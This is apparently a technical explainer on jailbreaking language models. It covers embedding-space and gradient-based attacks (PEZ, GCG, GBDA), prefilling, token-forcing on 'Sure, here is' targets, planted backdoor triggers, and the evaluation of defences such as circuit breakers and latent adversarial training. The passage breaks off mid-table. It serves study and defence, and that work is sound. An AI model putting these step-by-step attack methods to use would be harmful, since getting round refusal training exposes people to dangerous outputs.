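# Gradient-based embedding-space attacks on language models and the evaluation of defences trained against them

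## Embeddings, gradients and attacks on aligned models

An embedding attack is a way to make a language model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker alters the vectors of numbers that the model converts words into, rather than rewording the request. To find alterations that make the refused answer more likely, the attacker uses gradients, the derivatives also used to train the model. This requires a copy of the model's weights, so the attack can't be carried out through a chat window. Because the attack is fast and strong, researchers use it both to train defences and to test them, in the hope that a model that withstands it will also withstand attacks that are slower to simulate or that nobody has thought of yet.

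### From text to next-token probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a language model answers a question. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its index number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. English tokens mostly coincide with words, but a 12-word German title in the textbook becomes 27 tokens. The model then replaces each index number with an embedding, the vector that represents that token at the model's input. The embeddings pass through the layers of a neural network, which outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds its embedding to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

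The model converts a token's index number to a vector by looking it up in a table. As the textbook's chapter *Transformers* explains, this table is an embedding matrix with one row per token, so the vector for token 5 is row 5. Multiplying the matrix by a "one-hot" vector, all zeros except for a 1 in fifth place, gives the same row. These tables have grown. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026). For Qwen3.5-4B, a small model of 2026, *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 248,320 tokens and a width of 2,560, so the table holds about 636 million numbers. Even with that many tokens, almost no point in the 2,560-dimensional space is a token's embedding. Embedding attacks depend on the layers above the table processing the other points too, which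 they do because they perform arithmetic on whatever numbers they receive.

The network outputs a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1.

### What refusal training changes

Pretraining on large amounts of web text produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, including refusals of illegal or dangerous requests. In a further stage, called preference alignment, they train it on pairs of responses to favour the one that people or another model ranked higher. Refusal training here means the parts of both stages that teach a model to turn down harmful requests.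 Researchers who study attacks often call the resulting model "aligned", which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses in the narrow sense of not generating harmful content.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma models on 330 harmful instructions. The aligned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The base model, which had received no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when the researchers forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Evidently, pretraining had already taught the base model how to continue a refusal, so refusal training mostly needed to teach it to start one.

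Along the text of a harmful answer, the probabilities that the aligned and base models assigned to each token differed sharply for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. So the aligned model would rarely begin a harmful answer unaided, but once the answer had begun, the rest was about as likely as before alignment. Qi and colleagues then wrote the first tokens of a harmful answer into the model's reply, a technique known as prefilling. As they prefilled more tokens, the share of harmful completions from the aligned models rose from near zero to over 50%.

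They attribute this to the training data. People who write example responses do not normally write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In the preference stage the model learns from its own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, training has hardly any harmful beginnings to penalise. In later work, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the effect from the training gradients, which concentrate on the early tokens that begin a refusal and weaken at later positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the base-model preferences that survive at later positions to a weak training signal there. Consistent with this explanation, the model became more robust to several common exploits when Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal.

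The models in the 2024 experiments are now old. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow, but it cites the 2024 result for this, so its description is weak evidence about the newest systems.

### The loss on a target answer

An attacker who wants to exploit this needs a number that says how close the model is to giving a particular answer. Let x be the prompt and let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be the tokens of a target answer. The token-forcing loss is

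L = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all n tokens of the target. Each term takes the probability of one target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. If the model is certain to produce the target, L is zero. The less likely the target, the larger L becomes. Model training uses the same quantity, but there the developer adjusts the weights to lower it, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input.

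Zou and colleagues minimise the loss on an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the substance of the request, rather than on a complete harmful answer. They give two reasons for not using a complete answer. A request has many possible answers, and the written one may be far from the most likely for this model. A target that specific also can't be reused for other requests. They leave the rest of the answer to the model, which tends to carry on as it has begun, as the prefilling results would lead one to expect. The target needs to repeat the request because a bare "Sure" would also be the likely reply to a prompt that had changed the subject and asked for a joke.

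The opening is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) attacked embeddings with this kind of target and observed that the model sometimes repeated one phrase over and over after the opening.

### What the gradient says

The gradient of the loss L with respect to an input vector lists, for each coordinate of the vector, the rate at which L changes as that coordinate increases. Anyone with the model's weights can compute it by running the network once forwards and once backwards. Security researchers call access to the weights white-box access, and everyone has it for an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights.

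As a worked example, suppose developers have trained a toy model to refuse to name a fruit. One filler token, "now", follows the request. Its embedding (a, b) starts at (1, 0), and the attacker can change only this vector. The model begins its reply with either "Sorry" (score 2a) or "Sure" (score 2b). After "Sure", it says "pear" with probability 0.9, whatever the filler's embedding. The attacker's target answer is "Sure, pear" (ignoring the comma).

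When the vector is (1, 0), the scores are 2 for "Sorry" and 0 for "Sure", so softmax gives "Sure" a probability of 0.119. The loss, in natural logarithms, is −log 0.119 − log 0.9 = 2.127 + 0.105 = 2.232. Nearly all of it comes from the first token, which is the only token this model's refusal training affects.

The gradient at this point is (1.76, −1.76), so raising b by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.0176, and raising a by the same amount would increase it by as much. To reduce the loss, the attacker moves the vector against the gradient. A step of 0.4 times the gradient's length takes it to (0.30, 0.70), where "Sure" has a probability of 0.694 and the loss is 0.471. The model's likely response has changed from a refusal to a pear. A real attack changes thousands of coordinates at once and usually needs several steps, because the gradient changes as the vector moves.

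### Why text is harder to attack than images

The technique comes from research on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image, computed to maximise the network's error, could make the network misclassify it. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness mainly to the networks' linear behaviour and used this explanation to derive a fast way to generate adversarial examples.

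The standard method since then has been projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed at the centre of both attack and defence. The attacker first fixes the set of allowed changes, for example that no pixel may move by more than a small amount epsilon. Each step then has the form

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L))

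Here ∇L is the gradient of the classifier's loss on the correct label, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, and the projection Π moves the result to the nearest allowed image if the step leaves the permitted set. The plus sign makes the step raise the loss on the correct label. An attacker who wants to lower the loss on a chosen target uses a minus sign instead. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached very similar loss values nearly every time. They conjectured that a network that resisted this attack would resist any other attack that relies on gradients alone. They also trained networks against this attack, which is called adversarial training.

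An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly and still have an image, but can change a token only by replacing it with another vocabulary entry, whose embedding may be far away in an unhelpful direction. Gradients describe the effects of small changes, which token replacement doesn't allow.

The toy model shows how rounding to the nearest token can fail. Suppose its vocabulary has two more tokens that could fill the slot, "blue" at (−1, 1) and "stone" at (0, −1). The attack arrived at (0.30, 0.70), which is no token's embedding. The nearest token is still "now", at (1, 0), so an attacker who needs text and rounds to it returns to the starting token and its loss of 2.232. But "blue" would have given "Sure" a probability of 0.98, better than anything found so far. An attacker could find it by trying all three tokens, but Zou and colleagues used attack texts of 20 tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000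 allows about 10⁹⁰ of those, too many to try.

Some methods, such as PEZ and GCG, search for real tokens using the gradient as a rough guide. An embedding attack is not restricted to real tokens. It feeds the optimised vector directly to the network, which only someone running the model on their own machine can do. Schwinn and colleagues call these inputs out-of-distribution embeddings, since they correspond to no words and nothing like them occurs when people use the model.

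### Measuring success

To compare attacks, researchers need a shared list of things that a model should refuse. AdvBench (Zou and colleagues, 2023) consists of 500 harmful strings that the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions that the attacker tries to make it follow. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) lists 574 strings and 520 instructions for the later, expanded version. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, and a fixed procedure for running attacks and scoring the answers. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that both benchmarks are full of blatant trigger phrases that even an unskilled wrongdoer would rarely type, so a model can do well on them partly by reacting to those phrases.

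Evaluations usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack obtains an answer that a judge (a classifier or another language model) counts as harmful. This rate depends on the attack as much as on the model. Zou and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 100 AdvBench instructions, one at a time. PEZ succeeded on none of them and GCG on 56%. Schwinn and colleagues attacked the same model's embeddings and obtained the affirmative reply they were targeting on every AdvBench instruction, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes through the network. Their criterion is easier to meet because it counts only the reply's opening, not whether what follows is harmful. Even so, a developer who had run only PEZ would have measured a success rate of zero on a model that other attacks broke easily.

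Most newly proposed defences for image classifiers turned out to be flawed, as Schwinn and colleagues recount, and often the attacks that exposed them already existed when the defences appeared. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which concerns paraphrases that flip a text classifier's prediction, concludes that a successful attack is unambiguous evidence of a weakness, while a failed one means little unless the search is reported with it. If a laboratory trains a model against embedding attacks and reports that the success rate has fallen from 90% to 2%, the drop alone does not show whether the model became hard to attack or the attack searched badly.

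## Why embedding attacks stand in for real adversaries

How much a fall from 90% to 2% matters also depends on who might attack the model. Most attackers can only send a language model text, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do whatever they like with the network. Developers also worry about attacks that nobody has invented yet and about hidden triggers, which are phrases planted in the training data that set off bad behaviour. Researchers use embedding attacks to stand in for all of these threats, for a different reason in each case.

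### Who the adversary might be

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes two attackers who work through text. The first is a malicious user who wants the model to break its developer's rules. The second is a malicious third party who plants text where someone else's AI assistant will read it, such as in an email. Neither controls the whole input, because the chat software adds tokens that mark whose turn it is, including some after the attacker's last word.

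An embedding attack is a fast way to simulate attackers like these. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six text attacks on each of 300 harmful requests. This took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on a data-centre GPU, compared with about 5 seconds for an embedding attack. They call embedding attacks impractical in the real world, where attackers usually have only text access, but found that the success rate of embedding attacks helps predict that of text attacks.

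Anyone who has a model's weights can run an embedding attack on it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) point out in *Soft Prompt Threats* that a person can use an open-weight model on consumer hardware to spread dangerous information or try to influence an election, without using a company's service. How much this matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. In January 2024, when they wrote, the open-weight Mixtral-8x7b ranked seventh on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard that also included closed models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe current open-weight models as increasingly capable and consider resistance to tampering critical for that reason. They tested the safety of 21 such models but did not measure how far these models trail closed ones.

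Unknown attacks are harder to simulate because nobody has an example. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) borrows from safety engineering the principle of testing a system under stresses at least as extreme as those it will meet in use. Engineers, for example, design buildings to bear several times the intended load. An attacker who can set the input vectors freely has more power than one who can only enter text, so a model that withstands such an attacker should have some margin against text attacks that don't exist yet.

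A defence can also look good because its designers assumed an adversary it could easily stop. Schwinn and colleagues examined a 2023 defence that checks every substring of a prompt for harmful instructions. Its mathematical guarantee assumed that the attacker would include a recognisably harmful instruction. They replaced the harmful words with generic ones and used an optimised attack string to elicit a harmful answer without triggering the filter.

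### Text searches that missed known solutions

In early 2023, safety training seemed to work against the available text attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested two of them, ARCA and GBDA, which search for tokens that make a model produce a chosen output. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens in a chat to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. When the attacker's tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with neither chat nor safety training. Against Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid toxic output, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. The criterion was generous, since any reply containing the phrase counted, even one in which Vicuna swore and then said it was joking.

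Either Vicuna was robust or the searches were too weak to find its vulnerabilities. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they already knew had a solution. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia, placed many different token sequences in front of it, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", for instance, but when "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it closes the bracket instead. They used rare outputs like this as targets, choosing ones that about one sequence in a million would produce. For short sequences they could try every possibility, and for longer ones they sampled a million at random.

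An attack passed a test if it found any sequence that produced the target, even if it wasn't the one the researchers had found. With the same number of tokens as the researchers' sequence, ARCA passed 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they passed 30.6% and 9.5%. The targets were harmless words, and the model was GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to do better on aligned models, which are harder to attack.

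These rates give a rough idea of how little a failed search proves. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has a working attack string and that it has none. A search as weak as ARCA misses an existing string 88.9% of the time, and always fails if there is none. One failure therefore raises the probability that no string exists from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.889), or about 53%. The miss rate will be different on another model, and later searches are much stronger, but an evaluator needs some estimate of the miss rate to interpret a failure.

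### Images as a continuous input

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept pictures. In these models, an encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and another component maps them into the language model's embedding space, alongside the embeddings of the words. The vectors don't have to match any token, so an attacker can compute gradients back to the pixels and use projected gradient descent, as in older attacks on image classifiers.

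The attacks started from random images, ran for up to 500 steps and had no meaningful limit on how far the image could change. They succeeded every time on all four models tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. Mini GPT-4 passes its image vectors to a Vicuna whose weights its developers left unchanged, so attacks through a continuous input succeeded on a language model that had largely withstood attacks through text.

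Carlini and colleagues conjectured from this that a better text attack would also break aligned models. Some input vectors clearly produced toxic output, and the text searches of the time were missing solutions known to exist. The conjecture could have been wrong, since the vectors an image produces might have no counterpart in text. But GCG appeared the following month, and Schwinn and colleagues cite it as the kind of attack Carlini and colleagues had predicted.

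Images also weaken the claim that users of a hosted model can supply only tokens, because a service that accepts images gives users an input they can vary almost continuously. They still need gradients to compute an adversarial image, so for a closed model they would have to compute it on another model and hope that it transfers. An image can't produce every possible vector, but it can produce some that text can't. *LatentLens* (2026) compared nine combinations of language model and image encoder and found that image vectors were longer than text vectors in all of them, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

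### The containment argument

The main theoretical reason for using embedding attacks in place of text attacks is that they include them. Suppose the attacker controls n positions in the prompt and each embedding has d coordinates. A text attack chooses a sequence t of n tokens, which the model converts to the embeddings E(t). An embedding attack chooses any n × d numbers e. Every E(t) is one of the possible choices of e, so

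inf L(e) ≤ min L(E(t))

where L is the token-forcing loss, the left side ranges over all vectors and the right side over all texts of n tokens. (The infimum, "inf", is the lowest value, or the limit if the loss keeps falling without reaching one.) If no choice of vectors brings the loss below 5, no text does either.

In the toy model from the previous section, the best text used "blue" and had a loss of 0.123. With free vectors, the attacker can push the probability of "Sure" as close to 1 as desired, so the loss approaches 0.105, the part due to "pear". This is lower than 0.123, as the inequality requires.

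Using it in an evaluation is harder, because the evaluator knows only the loss that an optimiser reached, not the infimum. After one gradient step in the toy model, the loss was 0.471. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that no text could reach a lower loss, although "blue" does. This has happened with real models. Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to move its internal state away from the states that precede harmful answers. In their developers' evaluation, embedding attacks on a protected Llama 3 model had a 9.6% success rate. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the rate to 51.7% by changing the optimiser and the starting point, and to 100% by also sampling several answers per request during the attack.

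The embedding attacker and the text attacker must also control the same positions. If an embedding attack can change only 20 vectors, its failure does not show that the model would resist a text prompt in which the attacker chooses 300 tokens.

The loss on one target answer is also only a proxy for what the evaluator cares about, which is whether the model's answer is harmful. A version of the toy model might never say "Sure, pear" but still reply "Of course, pear", so a high loss on the target would not mean the model is protected. A low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer either.

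Although resistance to all vectors implies resistance to all text, a successful embedding attack need not have a counterpart in text. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised a single vector to make reasoning models write "Wait" or "But" after each step instead of finishing. Under this attack, one model reached its 4,000-token limit on every one of 50 maths problems. Replacing the vector with the nearest real token generally returned the loss to its level before the attack. Some other text might still work, as "blue" did in the toy model when rounding failed, but the embedding attack doesn't help find it.

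Unrestricted embedding attacks nearly always succeed. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that they broke essentially every defence it tested. An attack that breaks every model can't be used to rank them, so the paper lets the attacker change only some coordinates of each embedding, in one example 112 of the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. The restricted attack is more useful for comparisons, but it can no longer reproduce every token substitution, because another token's embedding will generally differ in the remaining coordinates too.

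### How much text a small ball contains

Researchers often restrict the attack in another way, by keeping each embedding inside a ball of fixed radius around its starting point. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used radii of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. The containment argument applies to such an attack only for texts whose embeddings lie inside the balls.

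The distance between two tokens can be calculated from the angle between their embedding vectors, once both are scaled to length 1. The cosine of that angle is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance is √(2 − 2·cosine), which is about 1.41 at right angles. In *LLaCO*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these cosines in eight language models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Between 94.8% and 99.9% of token pairs had a cosine within 0.1 of zero, which puts their scaled vectors about 1.34 to 1.48 apart.

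But the distance to the nearest neighbour matters most here, and tokens do have some closer neighbours. The average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour ranged from 0.23 in Qwen3-8B to 0.49 in Moonlight-16B, which correspond to distances of about 1.24 and 1.01 lengths. Even in Moonlight-16B, whose tokens lie closest together, 99% of the sampled tokens had no neighbour closer than about 0.62 lengths (a cosine of 0.81). That is six times the largest radius that Xhonneux and colleagues used. These conversions assume that all embeddings are equally long, which they aren't. Jia and colleagues also left out special tokens, such as those that mark turns.

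Embeddings in some older models are less spread out. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, found an average cosine of 0.27 between tokens in GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, a model from 2018. Typical pairs would still be farther apart than the length of one embedding. Tokens are also well separated in BERT-tiny, a much smaller model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distances between all 30,522 of its tokens and found that even the closest two differed by 0.030 in some coordinate, 30 times the radius it was testing. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) did find small distances between some tokens, including special tokens and punctuation marks, but swapping one punctuation mark for another is unlikely to help an attacker much.

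So with the radii in common use, the balls around a prompt usually contain no text other than the prompt. In the toy model, an attacker who can move the embedding of "now" by at most 0.1 can reduce the loss from 2.23 to 1.99, while replacing "now" with "blue", whose embedding is 2.24 away, would reduce it to 0.123. A developer could make the model safe everywhere inside the ball without changing how it responds to "blue".

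Training on small balls may still help against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it helped against several, whereas *MixAT* (2025) found models trained this way still vulnerable to a more varied set. Containment can't explain such a benefit, because the model has to generalise from vectors near the prompt to text far from it, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Hosted models and fine-tuning

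Critics of embedding attacks object that users of hosted models can't carry them out, because those models don't normally accept vectors as input. Even if a service did accept them, vectors computed on an open model wouldn't work on the hosted one, because different models have different embedding spaces. Schwinn and Geisler themselves call the attack unrealistically strong for judging proprietary models.

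Some researchers defend embedding attacks as a sanity check. Experience in other fields suggests that unrestricted attacks on continuous inputs should succeed, so when a developer reports that a model withstood one, the most likely explanation is that the attack was poor. This use doesn't assume that users will send embedding vectors. A successful attack on a hosted model is therefore weak evidence of danger from its users, though it does show that the model can still be made to produce the answer.

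People who hold the weights face no such restriction, but they can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals permanently. Che and colleagues tested how much access to the weights matters for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. Before unlearning, Llama 3 8B answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. The method with the best overall score, a form of circuit breakers, reduced this to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best of five text attacks raised it only to 28%, while the best of six attacks on the weights or internal vectors raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps.

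A developer who wants to release weights therefore can't rely only on embedding attacks, and even less on text attacks. An embedding attack is still worth running because it takes relatively little compute and an adversary might try it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues found that it needed less compute than fine-tuning to reach the same or a higher success rate. An embedding attack that succeeds reveals a real weakness, but fine-tuning may still work if it fails.

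### Failures that nobody has foreseen

The containment argument only partly covers hidden triggers. A trigger phrase is text, so an unrestricted attack could reach its embeddings. But a token-forcing attack needs a target answer, and a developer who doesn't know about the trigger may not know what it makes the model say either.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, propose attacking the hidden states, the vectors that the network computes in its inner layers. (The embeddings are the first in this series of vectors.) They state that they don't expect a real attacker to have access to the hidden states. They reason that an input causes a failure through the hidden states it produces. Many different inputs may lead to similar states, because the inner layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract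 form than the input does. Changing the hidden states directly may therefore cause the failure without anyone having to find the input that would. If developers then train the model to behave well in those states, they may remove the failure without having seen its trigger.

Some hidden states that the attack can produce don't correspond to any input. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it lets the attack cover failures that a search over inputs would miss. However, training may also correct behaviour that could never have occurred.

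They tested the idea by planting eight triggers in Llama 2 7B, each a keyword that made the model produce a nonsensical string. They then trained the model on ordinary examples without the keywords while perturbing either its embeddings or an early hidden layer. Attacks on the hidden layer removed the triggers more effectively on one dataset, and attacks on the embeddings did on the other. In some configurations, both kinds of training entrenched the triggers further, as did training with random perturbations.

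An image classifier trained against attacks on its hidden states was more robust to 18 kinds of attack absent from its training than one trained against attacks on the pixels. Pixel-based training made most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to those 18 kinds of attack, so training against a stand-in can do harm when the real adversary is different. For language models, Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They also found no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation, and their results were sensitive to which layer they attacked.

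## Searching for attack text with gradients: PEZ, GCG and later methods

To test whether a defence trained against embedding-space attacks also resists text attacks, an evaluator needs an attack that produces real tokens. Some methods replace one token at a time and use the gradient to choose which replacements to try. Others optimise a vector, or a set of weights over the vocabulary, and convert the result into tokens.

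A small example shows the difficulty they all face. Suppose the attacker can fill one slot in a prompt, and the loss depends on the slot's embedding (x, y):

L = 10(x − 0.5)² + (y − 0.5)²

The vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | Embedding | Distance from (0.5, 0.5) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | (0, 0) | 0.71 | 2.75 |
| P | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Q | (0.5, 1.1) | 0.60 | 0.36 |

An embedding attack can reach (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is zero. Rounding to the nearest token then gives P, with a loss of 0.90, although Q has a loss of only 0.36. No token has a lower loss than Q, so restricting the attack to tokens adds at least 0.36, and choosing P instead of Q adds the other 0.54. Rounding picks P because it weights distance equally in all directions, while this loss rises ten times as fast along x as along y.

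### From HotFlip to GBDA

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Trying every one-letter change would have meant running the classifier once for each. They estimated the effect of all the changes from one forward and one backward pass instead. If the slot holds token c, the estimated loss after replacing it with token w is

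L(w) ≈ L(c) + ∇L · (E(w) − E(c))

where E gives a token's embedding and ∇L is the gradient at E(c). HotFlip gets this from the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, which has one entry, ∇L · E(w), for every token w.

HotFlip could alter up to 10% of a story's characters, and for more than 90% of the stories it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried to train classifiers to resist the attack. HotFlip succeeded 98.2% of the time against the ordinary classifier, 87.4% after training with perturbed character embeddings, and 69.3% after training with HotFlip's own letter changes. The last classifier had an advantage because it was trained and tested on the same kind of attack. Still, this is early evidence that robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over only partly to changes in the text.

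The estimate is exact only for tiny movements, and a swap is a large one. In the toy example, the gradient at R is (−10, −1). The estimated change in loss is −8.5 for moving to P and −6.1 for moving to Q. Either change would make the loss negative, but this loss can't fall below zero. The true changes are −1.85 and −2.39, so the estimate also ranks the two tokens in the wrong order. At P, the gradient is (6, 0), and moving back to R has the best estimate. A search that always chose the move with the best estimate would alternate between R and P and never try Q.

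Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed *AutoPrompt* to find out what the language models BERT and RoBERTa had learned in pretraining. It searches for a few extra tokens that make a model fill in a blank correctly. It picks one slot, uses the estimate only to shortlist tokens, then runs the model on each and keeps the one that works best. With prompts found this way, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. ARCA, one of the text attacks that had little success against Vicuna in early 2023, refines the shortlist by computing gradients at several possible tokens instead of only at the current one.

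GBDA, the other attack in that test, searches for a probability distribution over tokens. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, gave every token w in the vocabulary an adjustable score θ for each slot. At each step GBDA adds random noise g to the scores, divides them by a temperature T and applies softmax:

π(w) = exp((θ(w) + g(w)) / T) / Σᵥ exp((θ(v) + g(v)) / T)

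The model receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by π. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the average resembles a real embedding, but the attacker can still compute gradients with respect to the scores. After optimising the scores, the attacker samples texts from the distribution until one works.

Guo and colleagues used GBDA to fool text classifiers, with penalties for clumsy wording and changes of meaning. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%. Zou and colleagues suspect that this focus on classifiers delayed attacks on chat models. Changing a classifier's answer with gibberish proves little, so researchers worked on preserving the meaning of the original text. An attacker who wants a chat model to stop refusing can use any text that works.

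### PEZ

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, developed PEZ to write prompts for image generators and text classifiers. Given a picture, for example, PEZ looks for a short text that would make an image generator produce something similar. It works as follows:

1. Start each slot's continuous vector at the embedding of a random token.
2. Find the real token nearest to each vector.
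3. Run the model on those tokens and compute the gradient of the loss at their embeddings.
4. Multiply the gradient by the step size and subtract it from the continuous vectors, leaving the tokens' embeddings alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end output the tokens nearest to the vectors.

Earlier methods rounded the vector to a token after every step and continued from the rounded vector, so they could get stuck. In the toy example, with a step size of 0.04, the first step from R leads to (0.4, 0.04), which is still nearest to R. Rounding would return the vector to (0, 0), and every later step would repeat the first. PEZ keeps (0.4, 0.04), applies R's gradient again and arrives at (0.8, 0.08), which is nearest to P. Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks with coarsely rounded weights, which train better when the optimiser keeps an unrounded copy.

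PEZ can still miss the best token, because it never compares one token's loss with another's. In the toy example, its vector swings between R and P for 38 updates, is nearest to Q on the 39th and moves away on the 40th. The published algorithm returns whichever token is nearest when it stops, so whether it returns Q depends on when it stops. Recording the loss of every token visited and returning the one with the lowest loss would solve the problem in this example.

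PEZ did well on the tasks it was built for. Wen and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to compare original pictures with ones generated from the recovered prompts. On pictures from the web, PEZ's eight-token prompts scored 0.697, while prompts of about 77 tokens from a tool that used a captioning model and a large bank of keywords scored 0.707.

Restricting prompts to real tokens lowered accuracy in text classification. With a PEZ prompt, GPT-2 Large classified the sentiment of 88.1% of film reviews correctly, compared with 93.4% for a soft prompt, whose vectors need not match any token. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that rounding a finished soft prompt to the nearest tokens makes it perform much worse, which is why PEZ rounds throughout the search.

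### GCG

GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, appeared five months after PEZ. Zou and colleagues designed it to make chat models answer requests that they would normally refuse. It extends AutoPrompt by considering every slot at each step. In their experiments the attack text was a suffix of 20 tokens after the request, and each step went as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current text, and estimate the loss for every possible one-token swap.
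2. In each of the 20 slots, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which gives 5,120 swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random, run the model on each resulting text and compute its exact loss.
4. Adopt the text with the lowest loss and start again.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 640,000 possible swaps, so GCG tests less than 0.1% of them in each step. The gradient only has to put some good swaps on the shortlist. In the toy example, a shortlist of two contains both P and Q. The estimate ranks P above Q, but the exact losses are 0.90 for P and 0.36 for Q, so GCG picks Q.

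As published, GCG adopts the best text in the batch even if the current text is better. In the next step of the toy search, the only swaps from Q lead to R and P, so GCG would move to P and raise the loss again. An evaluator should therefore save the best text found so far.

Most of GCG's computation goes into the exact evaluations. The attack evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 evaluations for a single request. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, measured 0.3 steps per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one data-centre GPU, even with half as many candidates. At that speed, 500 steps take about 28 minutes. This is too slow to repeat from scratch for every example in adversarial training, although one defence, R2D2, does train against GCG.

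### Comparing the methods on chat models

Zou and colleagues ran GBDA, PEZ, AutoPrompt and GCG for 500 steps each on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. Each attack searched for a new text for each of 100 strings and 100 instructions from AdvBench. The last column of the table comes from a universal attack, in which they optimised one suffix on 25 instructions and tried it on 100 others.

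| Method | Vicuna: strings | Vicuna: instructions | Llama 2: strings | Llama 2: instructions | Llama 2: unseen instructions, one suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% | 35% |
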